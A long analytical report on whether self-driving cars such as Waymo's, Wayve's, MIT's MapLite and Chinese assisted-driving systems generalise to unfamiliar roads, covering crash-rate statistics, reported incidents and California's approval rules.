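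If Waymo used its test drives in Denver only to validate the system, then the same software drove there as elsewhere, with a new map. If Waymo also trained on recordings from those drives, the software may have learned Denver's streets, as the models tested on nuScenes and NAVSIM learned the streets in those datasets. Waymo has not said how many miles its cars drove in Denver before the launch, or how much of the data from those drives it used for training.

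Waymo claims that each city needs less work than the last. Saswat Panigrahi, its chief product officer, told Fast Company (2025) that the work went faster in Los Angeles after Phoenix and San Francisco, faster still in Austin, and faster again in Atlanta. The pace of openings is consistent with this claim. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami that day and in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks, and credited a "generalizable Driver" and an operational playbook.

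The time from announcement to opening is a poor measure of how well the software generalises. Waymo took 13 months after announcing its Dallas service to open it to everyone, and it spent part of its time in each city setting up depots, training firefighters and talking with officials. It was also preparing many cities at once, which takes more staff but not necessarily better software.

A count of the new problems engineers had to fix in each city would be more useful, but Waymo doesn't appear to publish one. If they had to fix 200 problems in one city, 80 in the next and 20 in the one after, that would be good evidence for Panigrahi's claim. Waymo (2023) predicted that it would eventually find fewer novel situations in each new place. It also said that testing in Miami's rain helped its cars drive without a human in wet weather in California and Phoenix.

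Waymo chose Denver partly because it snows there. The company has tested in snow elsewhere, and the Ojai, the electric van it uses in Denver, has heaters and cleaning devices for its sensors. Cars with a person on board were in Denver during the winter, but driverless trips for employees began in July and the public service opened in September. This left a gap in the evidence, because the service opened before the cars had gone through a Denver winter without anyone at the wheel.

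### The size of the service in late 2026

Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its driverless rides to 14 cities. Las Vegas followed, with a service area of only 24 square miles in October. *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*, a UA.News article relaying a report by Electrek, reports that Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in May.

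On October 27, Waymo (2026) announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets within a week. That is about four times the area of the Denver service. After this expansion, the Bay Area service covered 350 square miles, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026).

Most of Waymo's new roads may therefore be in cities where it already operates. The streets of Torrance, which joined the Los Angeles service that week, were as new to the service as Denver's were in September. But Waymo's published crash rates combine all the streets in a metropolitan area, regardless of when Waymo added them.

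### Crash rates in five cities

Waymo publishes these rates on a web page that it updates several times a year. The September 2026 edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June. The table covers crashes in which anyone was reported injured, regardless of fault. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published mileage and rates with the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own intervals.

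| City | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
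| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's overall injury crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

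Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so the citywide rate is 4. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, its benchmark is 5.2 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). In practice, Waymo uses a fine grid of map cells instead of two areas. The adjustment is fair because a taxi service that works mostly downtown faces more dangerous streets than the average driver. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, since the traffic counts are annual averages.

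The human benchmarks vary far more between cities than Waymo's rates do. San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close. The percentages in the last column are therefore a poor guide to where the cars drive best. Los Angeles has the smallest percentage reduction partly because its human benchmark is low.

Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles, are the most informative rows for the question of new roads. Waymo's rate in Austin is the lowest of the five cities, and its rate in Atlanta is slightly below its rate in Los Angeles. Atlanta's interval is wide, and the true rate there could be three times the rate measured in Phoenix. But even the top of that interval is about a quarter of the local human benchmark. If the benchmark is roughly right, Waymo's preparation has worked in a city where it had relatively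 little experience.

Serious injuries are too rare to support a similar conclusion for Atlanta. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, which it reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have averaged only about two over the same distance and would have had none about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin (Carrier Management, 2026).

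The Austin data cover too few miles for the worrying result there to show that Waymo was bad at driving in a new city. Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS had only about 555,000 Austin miles from Waymo. At the study's average human crash rate, about four per million miles, people would have had roughly two crashes over that distance. One crash more or fewer would have changed the result by about 40 percentage points, so even a result of −40% would not have shown that Waymo drove well there.

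The two sources also differ on San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Both figures can be right because they cover different kinds of crash over different periods. IIHS itself found a much larger reduction in injury crashes than in crashes overall. How well Waymo appears to drive in a given city therefore depends heavily on the outcome chosen.

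### No separate figures for the newest cities

The mileages of the five cities in the table add up to the full 271.3 million, so the comparison leaves out the newer cities entirely, even though Waymo's cars had been driving without a human in Miami since November 2025 and carrying the public in Nashville since April. Denver's driverless trips began after the data ended.

Waymo says it shows only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. This rule is sensible, because an estimate for a city with half a million miles would be as uninformative as the IIHS figure for Austin. Pooling new cities with the others would not have helped much either, because a few million more miles would hardly change an average based on 271 million.

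The five-city average is hard to apply to other cities. When Waymo announced its Denver launch, it described its preparations there and said they build on a "proven safety record" of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes. Denver gets snow, but that record comes from other cities, none of which has appreciable snowfall, according to the page that presents it. The record also combines many software versions and more than one generation of vehicle, whereas Denver's riders travel in the newest generation.

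Recent driving does at least count heavily in the average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring self-driving cars, gives Waymo's mileage to the end of 2025 as 170.7 million in the four cities other than Atlanta. The total for those cities reached 262.7 million by June 2026, so about a third of the miles were driven in 2026. A sharp deterioration in that period would probably show in the totals.

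NHTSA requires Waymo to report its crashes in every city, including Denver, but without Denver's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate there. For the five older cities, Waymo offers its crash list and its miles per map cell for download and keeps earlier editions. Researchers could subtract one edition from the next to compare streets that joined the service recently with those that joined years ago. This would test Waymo's preparation better than comparing whole cities, because the software, local laws and climate would be nearly the same. No study of this kind appears to have been published.

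### When a mapped road changes

A self-driving car can meet situations that an accurate map and thorough testing of a city's streets have not prepared it for. Several of Waymo's worst problems have been of this kind.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet through a software update after a driverless car entered a flooded road. Two weeks later it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during severe weather. SFist (2026) links the suspension to further cases of cars driving into floodwater, so the recall evidently hadn't solved the problem. The map correctly showed the lanes under the water, but not how deep the water was.

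Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways, where they had carried passengers only since November 2025. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* explains that in the Bay Area, cars drove into closed lanes where crews were working, either because the software prioritised avoiding another hazard or because it did not recognise the construction zone properly.

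Waymo took its cars off freeways in all four places where they used them. It described such pauses as part of being a good neighbour and said it expected to resume soon, in a statement quoted in the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that in November the company again announced it was leaving all US freeways, while continuing to test there with staff on board.

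Waymo has driven most in Phoenix and the Bay Area, so long experience of a city did not prevent these failures. Experience may still help, but the failure rate can't be calculated. Waymo's cars pass more construction zones in these two areas than anywhere else, and the company doesn't publish how many they handle correctly. Thirteen incidents in 1,000 construction zones would be alarming, but 13 in a million might compare well with human drivers.

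School buses are a routine hazard for Waymo's cars. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. In Austin, the school district complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the software, but the district reported more violations after the company had already updated its cars. A map can't record where a bus will stop, and the rule is much the same on every street, so the car has to rely on its sensors and general knowledge of traffic law, as it would on an unmapped road.

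Later that month, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

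This failure depended on the number of cars affected at once. A single dark traffic light on an ordinary day would have produced one request and a quick reply, so years of successful driving on those streets would not have revealed the weakness. A similar failure followed the fireworks on July 4, 2026, also in San Francisco. Some cars stopped in heavy traffic, blocked the road for hours and needed towing after their batteries ran out.

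Such events barely affect Waymo's crash rates. A car that blocks a junction is counted only if another vehicle hits it, and a day when the company suspends service adds nothing because the cars drive no miles. The human benchmark covers a whole year of driving in all weather, including storms in which Waymo kept its cars off the road. This probably makes the comparison slightly too favourable to Waymo, though storms are too rare to explain a difference of 82%.

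None of these incidents shows that relying on a map is a mistake. A car without an HD map could also drive into floodwater or past a school bus. The map is most likely to have contributed to the incidents in construction zones, because a car might enter a closed lane that its map shows as open, but the published accounts don't establish that this happened.

### The map as part of the product

Waymo can reasonably object to judging its cars by how they drive without a map. Every driverless trip takes place in an area the company has mapped; a passenger in Denver, for example, can't order a ride to the mountains. The map is as much a part of the car's equipment as its lidar. Engineers might learn something by removing either one, but passengers and pedestrians face the risk of the complete system. Estimates of that risk should be based on how often the complete system crashes on the streets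 it serves.

On this view, if mapping every stop sign and testing for a year makes the cars safer, a company that does so deserves credit for the result. Failed attempts didn't count on Google's ten routes, but Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, and its crash rates are based on hundreds of millions of miles.

The defence also partly applies to new cities. Waymo argues that good results after each launch build confidence that its approval process will produce similar results in the next city. In this argument, the whole procedure of mapping, testing and approval carries over from Phoenix to Atlanta, and the low injury rate in Atlanta supports the argument. For a city council that wants to know what to expect from Waymo, this is more relevant than whether the car could drive without its map.

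The argument holds only if Waymo keeps the service inside the mapped area, keeps the map up to date, and prepares the twentieth city as carefully as the fifth, even when it opens several in a month. The floods and construction zones also show that conditions on a street inside the service area can be ones the system wasn't ready for. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is consistent with the argument, since the company narrowed the service when the results were poor. But it also means that the good results come from a service whose limits Waymo can change after each failure.

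These results can't be used to predict how the cars would drive on unmapped roads. All the published miles come from mapped streets, so the map's contribution can't be separated from that of the sensors and software. Two companies' cars could have identical crash records in the same mapped district even if one would stop at the first unmapped junction and the other would drive on with little difficulty.

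The results also do not show that Waymo's cars need their map to drive safely. The software might drive well on an unmapped street, and Waymo might use the map because it improves performance further. To find out, Waymo would have to run cars with safety drivers on comparable streets with and without the map, and count the interventions in each case. It does not appear to have published such a test.

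## Cars built to drive without a detailed map

Unlike Waymo, some developers have done without a detailed map from the start, including Tesla, the British company Wayve, a group at MIT and several Chinese carmakers. Their cars still store some information about the roads, and almost all their published results come from drives with a person ready to take over.

### MapLite on a rural test site

Researchers at MIT built MapLite for country roads, which often have no painted lines or kerbs for a car to follow. In *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Rural Environments without Detailed Prior Maps*, Ort, Paull and Rus (2018) call it "mapless", meaning that it has no precise, high-resolution map. It does have a road network from OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. The network consists of points with approximate coordinates, joined by lines that also store the traffic rules for each stretch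 of road. For 20,000 miles of road, such a map takes up about 3.5 GB, compared with 200 GB for the laser maps that Levinson and Thrun used.

Satellite positioning is accurate enough to identify which road the car is on. A route planner chooses the sequence of roads, and the car heads for the part of the visible road closest to the next point on the route. If OpenStreetMap puts that point in a field, the car stays on the road beside it.

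The car finds the road with lidar. As the sensor spins, each laser sweeps a ring across the ground. On a road, the measured distance changes smoothly from one reading to the next, while on grass or among trees it jumps about. The software follows the ring outwards from the road in front of the car until it finds a jump much larger than those on the road surface, and marks that point as the edge. It starts its search on the next ring from there. It then fits a curve to each edge and steers along the middle:

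y = y₀ + φ₀x + (C₀/2)x² + (C₁/6)x³

Here y is the sideways position of the road's centre at a distance x ahead, and y₀ is its position beside the car. φ₀ is the angle between the road and the car, C₀ is the curvature and C₁ is how fast the curvature changes. If a car is centred on a steady bend with a radius of 100 m, C₀ is 0.01 and the centre of the road 20 m ahead is 2 m to one side.

A single scan sometimes produces a badly wrong curve, so the software blends each new curve with the previous one, adjusted for the car's movement. In 700 scans, this raised the average error from 0.75 to 0.90 m, because the blended curve reacts more slowly. But it cut the share of curves that left the road from 2.4% to 0.7%, and the curves that still left it did so by an average of 0.10 m instead of 1.39 m.

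At a test site in Devens, Massachusetts, a Toyota Prius drove 1 km this way without intervention, at up to 36 km/h. Ort told Tech Briefs that the roads were closed to the public and that a complete system would also have to detect vehicles and pedestrians. With no oncoming traffic, the car could drive down the middle of the road. MIT News' *Self-driving cars for country roads* reported that MapLite was not yet reliable enough for mountain roads because it did not account for large changes in elevation.

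The engineers already had some experience of the Devens roads, although MIT News presents MapLite as a way to drive on roads a car has never been on before. Ort said that the team had earlier spent many hours recording sensor data and building dense maps in the same area, only to find them out of date a few days later because the trees had lost their leaves or snow had fallen. Such short-lived maps are a good argument for MapLite, but the earlier work also means that the team could have tuned the edge detector to the local roads.

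Ort and colleagues also suggest that detecting the road 35 m ahead would allow speeds well above 30 m/s (67 mph). This seems too optimistic, because even with hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 64 m to stop from 30 m/s, almost twice the distance at which MapLite could detect the road.

### Junctions and random destinations

The 1 km drive tested road-following more than navigation. *MapLite* (Ort, Murthy and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the first version needed a human to take over at junctions. The new version shifts and rotates the OpenStreetMap road network until its lines run through the lidar points that the software has classified as road. The car can then tell which visible branch is its turn.

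The researchers repeatedly gave the car a random destination near Devens and let it find its way there. It drove 16.1 km and crossed 107 junctions without an intervention. If the junctions were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.8% per junction (the upper 95% confidence limit). Choosing destinations at random kept the team from picking easy routes, but all the destinations lay in one small network of wooded roads. The team had also surveyed the edges of about 10 km of roads in rural Massachusetts to train and test the road classifier, and it is unclear from the paper whether the car later drove on those same roads.

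In the most useful experiment, the researchers removed one or two parts of the system at a time, drove each version twice on a 1.2 km route with ten junctions, and counted interventions.

| Version | Interventions per km | Typical distance from a reference drive |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 | 0.49 m |
| Network not aligned with the lidar data | 0 | Larger |
| Car follows the aligned network directly | 1.3 | Larger |
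| Both parts removed | Test stopped after 10 interventions | – |

The complete system was almost as accurate as a human driver, who was typically 0.43 m from the same reference drive. The car could drive without aligning the network, but it needed help when it could no longer plan a path from the lidar data. This is good evidence that its sensors, and not stored road geometry, kept it on the road. However, the sample is small, with only about three interventions (1.3 per km over two laps).

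### Wayve outside London

Wayve trains an end-to-end driving model on human driving and has tested it on far busier roads than those used to test MapLite. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, described the system to Just Auto as "mapless", but here too the word means only that the system works without HD maps. In 2019, when Wayve first demonstrated a car on roads it had not driven before, the car had cameras and a two-dimensional map, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*.

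Nearly all the results below come from Wayve or its investors.

| Test | Training data from the test area | Published result | Who chose the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five English cities, 2021 | None | More than 610 km driven | Wayve |
| United States, reported in 2025 | None at first, then 100 and 500 hours | "5 times" and "40 times" better | Apparently Wayve |
| Germany, reported in 2025 | None at first | "3 times" the first US result | Apparently Wayve |
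| 90 cities, 2025 | None in 14% of cities, sparse in 47% | More than 10,000 hours driven | Apparently Wayve |

In September 2021 Wayve took a model trained in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester for three weeks. Virgin's *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities*, an account by one of Wayve's investors, stresses that the company made no adaptations for any of the cities. The trip tested the model on roads it had not been trained on. The car drove 610 km, but that distance doesn't show how often interventions were needed. Wayve does not appear to have published the number of interventions, or a comparable number for London.

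### What "40 times better" implies

Wayve published comparisons instead of distances for the United States and Germany. It first drove in the US with a model that had no American training data. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of US driving, and 40-fold after another 400 hours, when the model matched its UK performance. Wayve collected the 500 hours within eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result more cautiously, as "approaching UK-equivalent performance".

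Neither report defines performance. If it means distance between interventions, a 40-fold improvement could be from 0.5 to 20 km or from 50 to 2,000 km, but only the car that reached 2,000 km would be of much practical use.

The ratios give a rough estimate of the generalisation gap, which Wayve doesn't emphasise in its publicity. If the model had to become 40 times better in the US to match its UK performance, it started there at about a fortieth of the UK level. The first German result was three times the first US result, so it would be about a thirteenth of the UK level. This assumes that Wayve used the same measure throughout and counted the 40-fold improvement from the first US result. If so, the model adapted quickly but at first drove far worse in a new country than at home.

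EV Magazine attributes the model's better start in Germany to more varied training data. A simpler explanation for part of the improvement is that the model had already learned from American driving to keep right, whereas going from Britain to the US had meant switching sides of the road. A test in another country with left-hand traffic would have separated the two effects.

If Wayve measured the improvement on streets where it had just collected the 500 hours of data, part of the gain may come from memorising those streets. This is less of a concern for its tests of particular skills, such as handling four-way stops and turning right on red, because the rules are similar across many American streets. Pass rates on these tests rose considerably as the local data grew from 10 to 500 hours, but EV Magazine calls the method "offroad evaluation", which suggests that Wayve used recordings or simulation.

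Later figures from Japan are equally hard to interpret. EVMagz reports that Wayve doubled its performance there within a month, with local data making up only 1% of the total, but 1% of a very large dataset can still be a lot of driving.

### Ninety cities, about thirteen without data

In 2025, Wayve began its broadest test, in which it set out to drive one model in 500 cities. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90, which the company visited in 90 days. Wayve did not retrain the model along the way, so all the results come from the same software, unlike those from Google's ten routes. The cars averaged more than 110 hours of driving per city.

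Wayve's test cars had never driven themselves in 62% of the 90 cities (about 56). But carmakers and other partners had supplied some data from most of those, and only 14% of the 90 (about 13) were absent from the training data.

Even these cities may have been close to places the model had trained on. Wayve's slides give Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities with no data. If this is the Minato in central Tokyo, it is a ward of a city where Wayve's own fleet collects training data. The model would then have trained on similar signs, road markings and driving habits, even if Minato's streets were new to it.

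By early 2026 Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, calls all of them "zero-shot", meaning that Wayve did no city-specific fine-tuning beforehand. Research on city transfer uses the term only when there is no training data from the test city, and only about 13 of the first 90 cities would qualify under that definition. The investor's definition is a much easier test to meet, though it isn't wrong, since a carmaker may care mainly about avoiding local engineering work.

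Wayve's written account gives no intervention rates. Comparing the rates for the roughly 13 cities with no data, the 42 with sparse data and the 35 with more could show how much more often the model requires intervention in cities it has no data from. A fair comparison would need cities of similar difficulty, but with 90 of them, Wayve could match dense centres with dense centres and small towns with small towns.

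Independent evidence is scarce. A reviewer from Driving Vision News (2026) took a single ride in a Ford Mustang Mach-E from Wayve's base in Leonberg, near Stuttgart. The review is an outsider's impression, and the ride took place in one of the four areas where Wayve's fleet collects training data.

### What a Chinese car may still know about a street

Several Chinese carmakers sell driver assistance for city streets that they advertise as needing no HD map. Besides a navigation map, such a car may carry lane data that customers' cars have collected, or it may store information about the street in a form that does not resemble a map.

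*Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, 2023) describes a shared memory of roads that cars build as they drive. The system divides the world into tiles, all empty at first. When a car drives through a tile, a neural network turns the car's sensor data into numerical features of the road as seen from above. The network combines these with any features already stored for that tile, predicts the nearby lanes from the result, and stores the improved features for the next car. Building this memory doesn't require a survey team or hand-drawn lanes.

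A car with this memory would drive a street without a detailed map on its first visit. By its tenth visit, or after nine other customers had driven through, it could draw on records of those earlier drives. In the NAVSIM experiment with memories of earlier drives, stored camera features replaced most of what the live cameras contributed to the score, which suggests how much this could help.

The driving model itself can also store the same information. Bansal describes a growing belief in the industry that end-to-end models can "learn the map" from camera data, which would make a separate map optional. Michael Harrell, who heads map engineering at TomTom, disagrees because such a model's predictions can be detailed but wrong.

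It is unclear which Chinese systems use which of these sources, and the phrase "no HD map" does not distinguish between them. A good drive in Shanghai or Shenzhen, where many customers' cars pass every day, is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would drive in a provincial town.

### Dongchedi's staged hazards

Dongchedi, a car-information platform owned by ByteDance, ran the best-known independent tests of Chinese driver assistance with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that they published results for 36 cars on July 23, 2025. They used mannequins and mock vehicles to stage 15 typical accident situations, which the carmakers did not choose. Six were on a highway and nine were in city traffic.

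Dongchedi closed a real road for the highway part of the test. According to EVMagz, the hazards included a car cutting in abruptly, a truck parked in an unlit construction zone, an aggressive merge and a dummy wild boar running into the road. Most cars passed the emergency-braking test, but many struggled with the more complex situations.

Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios, the best score. The Denza Z9GT, from BYD, and the Aito M9, which uses Huawei's technology, each passed three, and Xiaomi's SU7 passed only one.

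The number of runs is less certain. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216 crashes, but this is almost certainly the number of planned runs, since it equals 36 cars times six scenarios and some of the cars passed. ChinaEVHome counts 183 highway tests, which suggests that some cars skipped some scenarios. For the city part, Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* reports the equivalent of nine scenarios per car. Added to the six highway scenarios, this matches ChinaEVHome's total of 15. Tesla's Model X also came first in the city part, while several cars hit child mannequins.

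Each car drove each scenario only once, so chance affects the scores. If all 36 cars had a 50% chance of passing each highway scenario, about four of them would pass five or more. Two Tesla models reached that score, which is harder to explain by luck, but the difference between passing three scenarios and passing two means very little.

According to iChongqing, critics complained that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked a car's sensors. The first objection is serious even if the others are unfounded, because a half-second difference in when a mock vehicle pulls out can determine whether the tested car crashes. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the specific scenarios and do not represent the systems' overall ability.

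Elon Musk said Tesla had achieved the top results even though restrictions on exporting data from China left it without local training data. If that is accurate, it is encouraging evidence that the software can handle emergencies in another country. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar streets, because a map of the lanes does little to help a car avoid a wild boar, and Chinese companies with far better access to local recordings did worse.

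Dongchedi's highway test therefore resembles Fail2Drive more than a test of mapless driving. It put unusual situations on one stretch of road, where some of the cars may have had a detailed map. Testing the advertised claim would require driving the same cars on streets their makers' fleets rarely visit and on comparable streets they visit often. The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute ran a larger programme in 2025, covering more than 40 models and over 50 highway and city situations, as reported in GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). The programme found a significant overall improvement in the technology, but it also organised its tests by type of hazard.

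### When a driver prevents the failures

The Chinese systems in these tests are Level 2 driver assistance, meaning the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Wayve likewise describes the driving on its 90-city tour as supervised. In the company's first demonstration, a safety driver occasionally corrected the car, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. MapLite's test car also had a safety driver. Whatever map they use, all of these systems differ from Waymo's driverless service in having a person in the car to supervise the driving.

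A safety driver makes it possible to test on new roads, but the driver's interventions also hide how serious the failures would have been. Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van and the driver corrects the steering. Without the driver, the car might have corrected itself a moment later, stopped and blocked the lane, or hit the van. The log records one intervention whichever of these would have happened. If the company then publishes only the distance driven, readers can't tell that the driver intervened.

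Crash counts from supervised driving are even less informative, because a trained person corrects the cars' mistakes. Wayve's 10,000 hours come to about 186,000 miles, assuming an average speed of 30 km/h. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's five cities, ordinary drivers would average 0.7 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about half the time. A record with no injury crashes would therefore be weak evidence of safety even if the cars had driven unsupervised.

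Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, scores assisted-driving systems separately on assistance (how well the system helps the driver and keeps them properly informed) and safety backup (how well the car copes when something goes wrong). Tesla's Model S received 94% for safety backup but only 30% for assistance in Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). Euro NCAP believes that the name Autopilot and Tesla's marketing mislead people about what the system can do. A driver who overestimates the system watches less closely, which matters most on an unfamiliar road, where the car is more likely to need help.

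An occasional wrong lane prediction may be acceptable only with an attentive driver. Bateman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that predicting maps from live sensor data well enough for safe driverless use "remains a significant challenge". Wayve is now preparing a robotaxi service with Uber. If Wayve removes the safety drivers and publishes the service's crashes and stoppages by city, the record will show for the first time what happens when a car without an HD map makes a mistake on a new street with nobody there to correct it.

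## What approval rules ask about where a car was tested

In many places a company needs a regulator's approval before it can carry the public in driverless cars. California requires a set number of test miles in the area where the company wants to operate, though a regulator could instead base its decision on drives along roads that the company neither chose nor prepared. The United Nations and the European Union have rules for approving types of vehicle, and the UN's rules rely heavily on the maker's own safety argument.

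### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first consulted the public on its revised rules in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and then made two rounds of changes. The DMV adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others in stages. The rules cover cars that can drive without a person monitoring them, so they exclude systems that need constant supervision, such as Tesla's FSD.

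In California, a company that wants to run a driverless service needs three permits in turn. The first allows tests with a trained person in the driver's seat, and the second allows tests with the seat empty. Members of the public may ride along during testing, but the company can't charge them. The third, a deployment permit, allows the company to run a commercial service or sell self-driving cars. Waymo voluntarily went through similar stages in Denver.

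California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars at each of the first two stages. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Covington, puts the total at 100,000 miles before a driverless commercial service can open. Tesla has driven 562 test miles in the state since 2016, about 1% of what the first stage requires.

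The company must also submit a safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a "structured argument" that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe the evidence that the hardware, software and fleet operations are safe. The company can also choose to describe how its tests cover dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified, which is the closest the definition comes to covering unfamiliar roads.

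### Miles "throughout" the intended domain

The main rule on where to test is in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). A company must certify that it has driven the required miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The table shows the miles required when a company applies for a deployment permit and when it later expands.

| Vehicle | First application | Expansion |
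|---|---|---|
| Car | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 with a driver and 500,000 without | 250,000 |

Truck companies can drive most of these miles in other states, but they need at least 200,000 miles in California for a first application and 50,000 for an expansion. They may only use specified routes. In August 2026 the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak some of the first permits to test heavy trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters, a trade union, had sued the DMV over the truck rules.

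The word "throughout" should prevent a company from driving all its miles on one easy road. However, the deployment article doesn't require a minimum number of streets or specify who chooses the test roads, so in practice the company chooses them. The article also doesn't forbid the company to map the roads or practise on them first. Some practice is even required, because before any test on public roads the company must have tested its cars under controlled conditions that "simulate, as closely as practicable" each intended domain.

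How much test mileage shows about performance on new roads depends on the size of the test area. In a district with 500 miles of streets, a car that drives 50,000 miles covers each street 100 times on average, so every street becomes familiar. In a region with 100,000 miles of road, the same mileage covers at most half of the roads. That sample can be good evidence about the rest, but not if the company picks easy roads to test on.

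The DMV also seems to require less information than before about where a car was tested. An older rule required a company to "describe all locations where the vehicle has been tested", but the numbering of the marked-up text indicates that the revision deleted this requirement. The applicant now reports its total test miles in the domain. It must still give local authorities a list of all the public roads where its cars will operate.

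The required mileage is also too low to establish a crash rate. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's five cities, ordinary drivers would average 0.19 injury crashes over 50,000 miles and would have none 83% of the time. The requirement is better understood as a minimum amount of experience in the area.

The DMV can request information beyond these figures, consult outside experts on the safety case, and refuse a permit if the testing doesn't convince it that the risk is reasonable. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The DMV could therefore ask for results from roads that a company hadn't prepared, but the rules don't require it to.

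### Bad weather and wrong maps

Trucks must complete their first 500,000 miles "in all conditions" in which the company intends to use them. The equivalent clause for cars lacks those words, but "throughout" the domain arguably covers weather and time of day, since a domain includes both by definition. However, the clause sets no minimum for miles at night or in rain, so a company could meet the total with very few of either.

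A company can also exclude a condition instead of testing in it. The application must list the conditions in which the cars can't operate reliably, and the rules give snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. Exclusion is sensible for a car that stays parked when it snows, but it works less well for conditions that begin during a trip, because the car has to recognise them before it can avoid them. Waymo's cars failed to do this when they drove into floodwater. California requires the company to describe how the car will react in such cases, but the deployment article doesn't require a road test of that reaction.

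The rules on maps similarly require the company to certify that it has a process for updating its "location and mapping information" as roads change. If it sells cars to the public, it must prevent them from driving themselves until their owners have installed any update it has released.

Both requirements shorten the time a car spends with an outdated map, but they don't show how the car behaves after a road changes and before the update arrives. The article doesn't require testing a car with a wrong map, as Sato and colleagues did in simulation. Such a test would be especially relevant to construction zones.

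### Adding a new area in California

A company needs the DMV to approve an amended permit before it makes any of seven changes. One is operating in a geographic area its current permit doesn't cover. The others are changing the level of automation, adding a new type of road, raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, removing an excluded condition, using a new vehicle model, and operating on new days or at new hours. The company has to update its safety case and certify another 25,000 miles. It may use simulation as well as road tests for the safety case.

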